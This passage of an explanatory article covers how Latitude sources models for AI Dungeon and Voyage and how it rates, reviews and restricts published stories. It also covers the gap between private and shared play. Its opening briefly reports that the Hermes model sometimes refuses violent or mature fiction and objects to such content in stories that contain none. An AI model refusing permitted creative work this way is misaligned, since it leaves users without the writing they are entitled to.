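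Open models can also refuse to write a scene. Latitude says that Hermes sometimes declines violent or mature material, and occasionally objects to such material in stories that contain none. But Latitude can retrain an open model, and no supplier can withdraw the copy it holds. It built Equinox by retraining Gemma, partly for "reduced refusals." Latitude's *Equinox-31B* explains that the training mixed Wayfarer's harsh adventures with Hearthfire's slower stories. Latitude released the model for anyone to download. Featherless' *Equinox-31B* (2026) dates the release to May 2026 and describes the licence as permissive.

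Walton's 2021 forecast has therefore partly come true. Open models caught up enough to fill the game's list of models, but Latitude does not seem to host all of them. In 2024 it mentioned fixing faults with its "providers", and in 2026 it named retirement by a provider as one of the main reasons models leave the game. If one company stops offering an open model, though, Latitude can look for another that runs it, which it could not do with GPT-3 in 2021.

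Latitude has gone back to using a supplier's hosted models for its newer product, Voyage. The role-playing platform, launched in April 2026, uses Google's Gemini models, as Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reported. Unlike Gemma, Gemini cannot be downloaded, so Google controls access to it much as OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3. Google's AI Futures Fund is also among Latitude's latest backers, according to Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*.

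## Published content: ratings, review and the stricter rule on Voyage

A player who publishes a story on AI Dungeon gives up most of the protection Latitude promises for private play. Software rates the work before it appears, moderators can change the rating or block the work, and the player can lose the right to publish. Latitude built this system in stages after a period in 2021 when it switched off public sharing.

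### Publishing stops and returns

Until April 2021 players could share their work through a feature called Explore, which held more than 70,000 public scenarios, according to Utah Business. Many of the shared stories were pornographic. By mid-May, about three weeks after the filter appeared, Latitude had disabled the feature. The reporter didn't give a reason, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Latitude says its troubles that year began with published stories.

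In an undated roadmap, probably from near the end of 2021, Latitude listed "the return of content publishing and search" among the changes of the past few months. That would put the return in the second half of the year, but the roadmap doesn't give the exact day.

### From one tag to four ratings

For some time afterwards, creators had only one label for adult material, NSFW. Latitude hid work with this tag from players who had turned on Safe browsing. In the 2023 version of the *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines*, the tag covered explicit sex, fetishes and graphic gore. A war story with one detailed dismemberment therefore got the same label as pornography, and readers who objected to only one of the two couldn't tell them apart by the tag.

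Latitude replaced the tag with four ratings as part of a release called Phoenix, which players were using by October 2023, according to Latitude's update notes. The current version of Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* compares the first three to film and game ratings:

- **Everyone** is close to a PG film. Heroes can defeat a dragon, and pirates can capture an enemy captain without serious injury.
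- **Teen** is close to PG-13. Characters can die or get hurt, but without gore, and there can be flirting and one strong swear word.
- **Mature** is close to R. It takes in realistic war, serial killers, and sex that the author implies without describing.
- **Unrated** is for adults. It allows explicit sex between consenting adults and extreme gore.

Unrated also includes work that nobody has rated, so the label doesn't tell a reader whether a scenario is pornographic or just unchecked.

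Latitude bars some content from publication at any rating, including hate speech, plagiarism, harassment of real people, sexual violence, sexual content involving minors and, since 2023, sex between relatives. A disclaimer doesn't exempt a story from these rules. A note that all characters are adults makes no difference if the setting implies they are underage, and the story itself has to make consent clear.

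Below that line, a single detail can decide the rating. A scenario is rated at least Mature if it mentions a succubus or includes a polyamorous relationship, even if the story contains no sex. Including the acronym "NSFW" makes a scenario Unrated. If a scenario offers several starting choices, the whole scenario takes the rating of the most adult one. These rules are easy to apply consistently, but they can put a mild story in the same category as a brutal one.

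Latitude also keeps changing what each rating covers. In November 2025 it moved intense body horror from Mature to Unrated, along with characters defined mainly by their sexual attributes. A scenario rated correctly in October could therefore have been in the wrong category a month later.

### The rating check and human review

Before a player can publish a work, an AI tool reads and rates it. Latitude requires a new check for every later change, which prevents creators from getting a mild draft approved and then adding explicit scenes.

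On its help pages, Latitude describes the tool as assigning the rating. In its newer guidelines, it expects creators to set the rating themselves and "highly" encourages them to consider the tool's suggestion, so the tool may now be only advisory. Moderators can overrule the creator by changing a rating and locking it.

A creator who thinks the tool has made a mistake can ask on Discord for a person to review the work, or dispute a moderator's decision by email. Latitude tells creators that "AI can make mistakes" and advises them to learn the guidelines themselves. Unlike the human review of April 2021, this review happens at the creator's request and concerns work meant for the public.

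Cover images go through a separate check. In 2023 Latitude banned all NSFW images. In a later, undated version of the rules, Latitude describes software that rates the picture and any words in it, then applies the stricter rating. The scale is much stricter about clothing than about weapons. A miniskirt can raise an image to Teen and visible underwear raises it to Mature "almost immediately," but an image of someone simply holding a gun stays at Everyone. Pornographic covers are still forbidden, even on an Unrated scenario that contains explicit sex.

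Penalties range from deleting a comment to permanently stopping a player from publishing. Latitude may ban a player from the whole platform for evading such a restriction, or for especially serious or frequent violations. Latitude doesn't punish people for what happens in their private stories, but a platform ban would presumably end private play too, so players could lose access to those stories because of something they published.

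### The search filter

Players use one setting to limit what the model writes for them and another to limit which published work they see. Latitude separated the two because some players write NSFW stories but don't want to come across other people's while browsing.

The search filter defaults to Teen, so new players won't find Mature or Unrated work unless they change the setting. This makes the line between Teen and Mature the most important one for a creator who wants readers. A gentle story about three adults in a relationship doesn't qualify as Teen, and neither does a comedy that mentions a succubus once.

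The ratings describe the published work and don't limit what happens when someone plays it. A player who opens an Everyone scenario with the model set to Mature can make the story much darker. The model's setting starts at Safe, so a new player who opens a Teen scenario can get tamer replies than the rating suggests.

### The reasons for a stricter standard

Latitude briefly explains, in unsigned statements, why it treats shared work differently. According to its help pages, creators agree to the guidelines when they make something public, "for the safety of everyone on the platform." The company says it wants AI Dungeon to be a safe place to discover other people's work and a private place to explore one's own ideas.

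Even angry players seem to have accepted the distinction between private and published content in 2021. In a Wired article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a player called Mimi, who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, objected to staff reading private fiction. But she and other upset users said they understood why Latitude wanted to police what the public could see.

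Walton discussed moderation in early 2026 on The NFX Podcast, in the episode *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*. He said Latitude had been caught between OpenAI and its own players. Some people had wanted it to flag what users did and ban rule-breakers, as social media companies do, but he said this felt like "a huge invasion of people's privacy" in private play. He now favoured putting some guardrails on the AI and letting people play freely within them, without worrying that somebody would read their stories. He thought the rest of the industry had moved the same way.

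That is an argument for leaving private play alone, but Walton didn't explain why published work needs stricter rules. He said only that platforms for user-made content "are just hard." Latitude still uses much of the social media model for published work, including removals, restrictions and bans.

He also said that the community was "very happy" with the company's approach. He was speaking to James Currier of NFX, which has invested in Latitude since 2020, and he offered no survey or complaint figures. He said that the user base had grown a lot in the past couple of years, but players who disliked the rules may have left.

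### Voyage's rules

Latitude launched Voyage in an expanded beta on 21 April 2026. Players can build and share whole worlds and add mods to them. According to Outlook Respawn, Latitude said that some worlds contained mature content like that on Steam, the online games shop, and that "robust safety measures and parental controls" would filter out inappropriate material. The article doesn't describe the controls, so it is hard to judge what a parent could block. Latitude mentioned neither safety nor parental controls in its launch announcement.

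The rules were more specific by August. Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* use the Everyone, Teen and Mature ratings but have no Unrated level. Mature worlds can have strong romantic or suggestive tension, but explicit sexual content cannot be published.

Latitude gives no reason for this stricter rule in the guidelines or the launch announcement. Walton's remarks about safety on The NFX Podcast concerned AI Dungeon's history and don't explain the rule either.

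Latitude also says it rates a Voyage world by its overall tone and themes, so one isolated moment shouldn't decide the rating. A cheerful world with a single grim murder could remain Teen. But the same guidelines include a sentence, also found in AI Dungeon's, that automatically raises the rating for any mention of higher-rated content. Read literally, that sentence would make the cheerful world Mature. Latitude may have copied it from the older rules without noticing the conflict. Until Latitude fixes this, creators depend on the moderators' judgment.

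The test of overall tone explicitly excludes unpublishable content. A single explicit sex scene is enough to keep a world from being published, even if it is a small part of that world.

### One scenario by every route

Suppose a creator writes a scenario in which two adult travellers meet at an inn and have explicit, clearly consensual sex. Nothing else in the scenario breaks a rule. On Voyage, the same material would be part of a world.

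| Route | AI Dungeon | Voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Allowed. The guidelines don't apply, and the one fixed limit concerns the sexual exploitation of children. | Allowed, for the same reason. |
| Shared by link | Allowed if made for personal use. Latitude exempts such unlisted work from the guidelines. | Allowed on the same condition. |
| Published | Allowed as Unrated, the level for explicit sex between consenting adults. | Not allowed. Explicit sexual content is unpublishable. |

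The creator is allowed to keep the scenario, but the model might not continue it. On AI Dungeon, she would at least have to raise the safety level from its default. If she publishes the scenario, the cover can't be pornographic, and readers have to change their search filter to find the scenario. To publish on Voyage, she would have to rewrite the scene to only imply sex, which should fit the Mature rating.

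Latitude mentions unlisted scenarios in the guidelines, but on an older help page it says that every AI Dungeon scenario is a draft, visible only to its author, until it is published. Latitude may have added link sharing for scenarios later. If not, a creator who wants to share an unpublished scenario by link would have to start an adventure from it and share the adventure.

### Work shared by link

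Unlisted work doesn't appear in search, but anyone with the link can open it. Latitude doesn't moderate it if the creator made it "for personal use," a phrase the company doesn't define. Sending a story to two friends surely qualifies. Posting the link on a forum with thousands of members is harder to classify, because the story is still unlisted but can reach more people than many published scenarios do.

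The visibility setting could determine whether the guidelines apply, so that they never apply to an unlisted story. This reading is simple, but it would let a Voyage creator distribute an explicit world widely just by leaving it out of search. Alternatively, a widely shared story could stop counting as personal use, so the guidelines would apply again. This fits the wording better, since "for personal use" would otherwise add nothing, but Latitude doesn't say how many readers a story can have before that happens.

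The second interpretation would also be difficult to enforce. Latitude says that nobody at the company reads unpublished content, so it would normally learn about a widely shared link only from someone who had opened it. Latitude could solve that problem by checking every unlisted story, but it would then be reading what friends send each other, which is close to what players objected to in 2021.

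People who open a link also get less warning than people who browse. AI Dungeon checks a story's rating before publication, so an unlisted story may have no rating, and the search filter can't hide a story that a reader opens from a link. The reader's safety level limits what the model writes if they continue the story, but it may not cover everything the author has already written.
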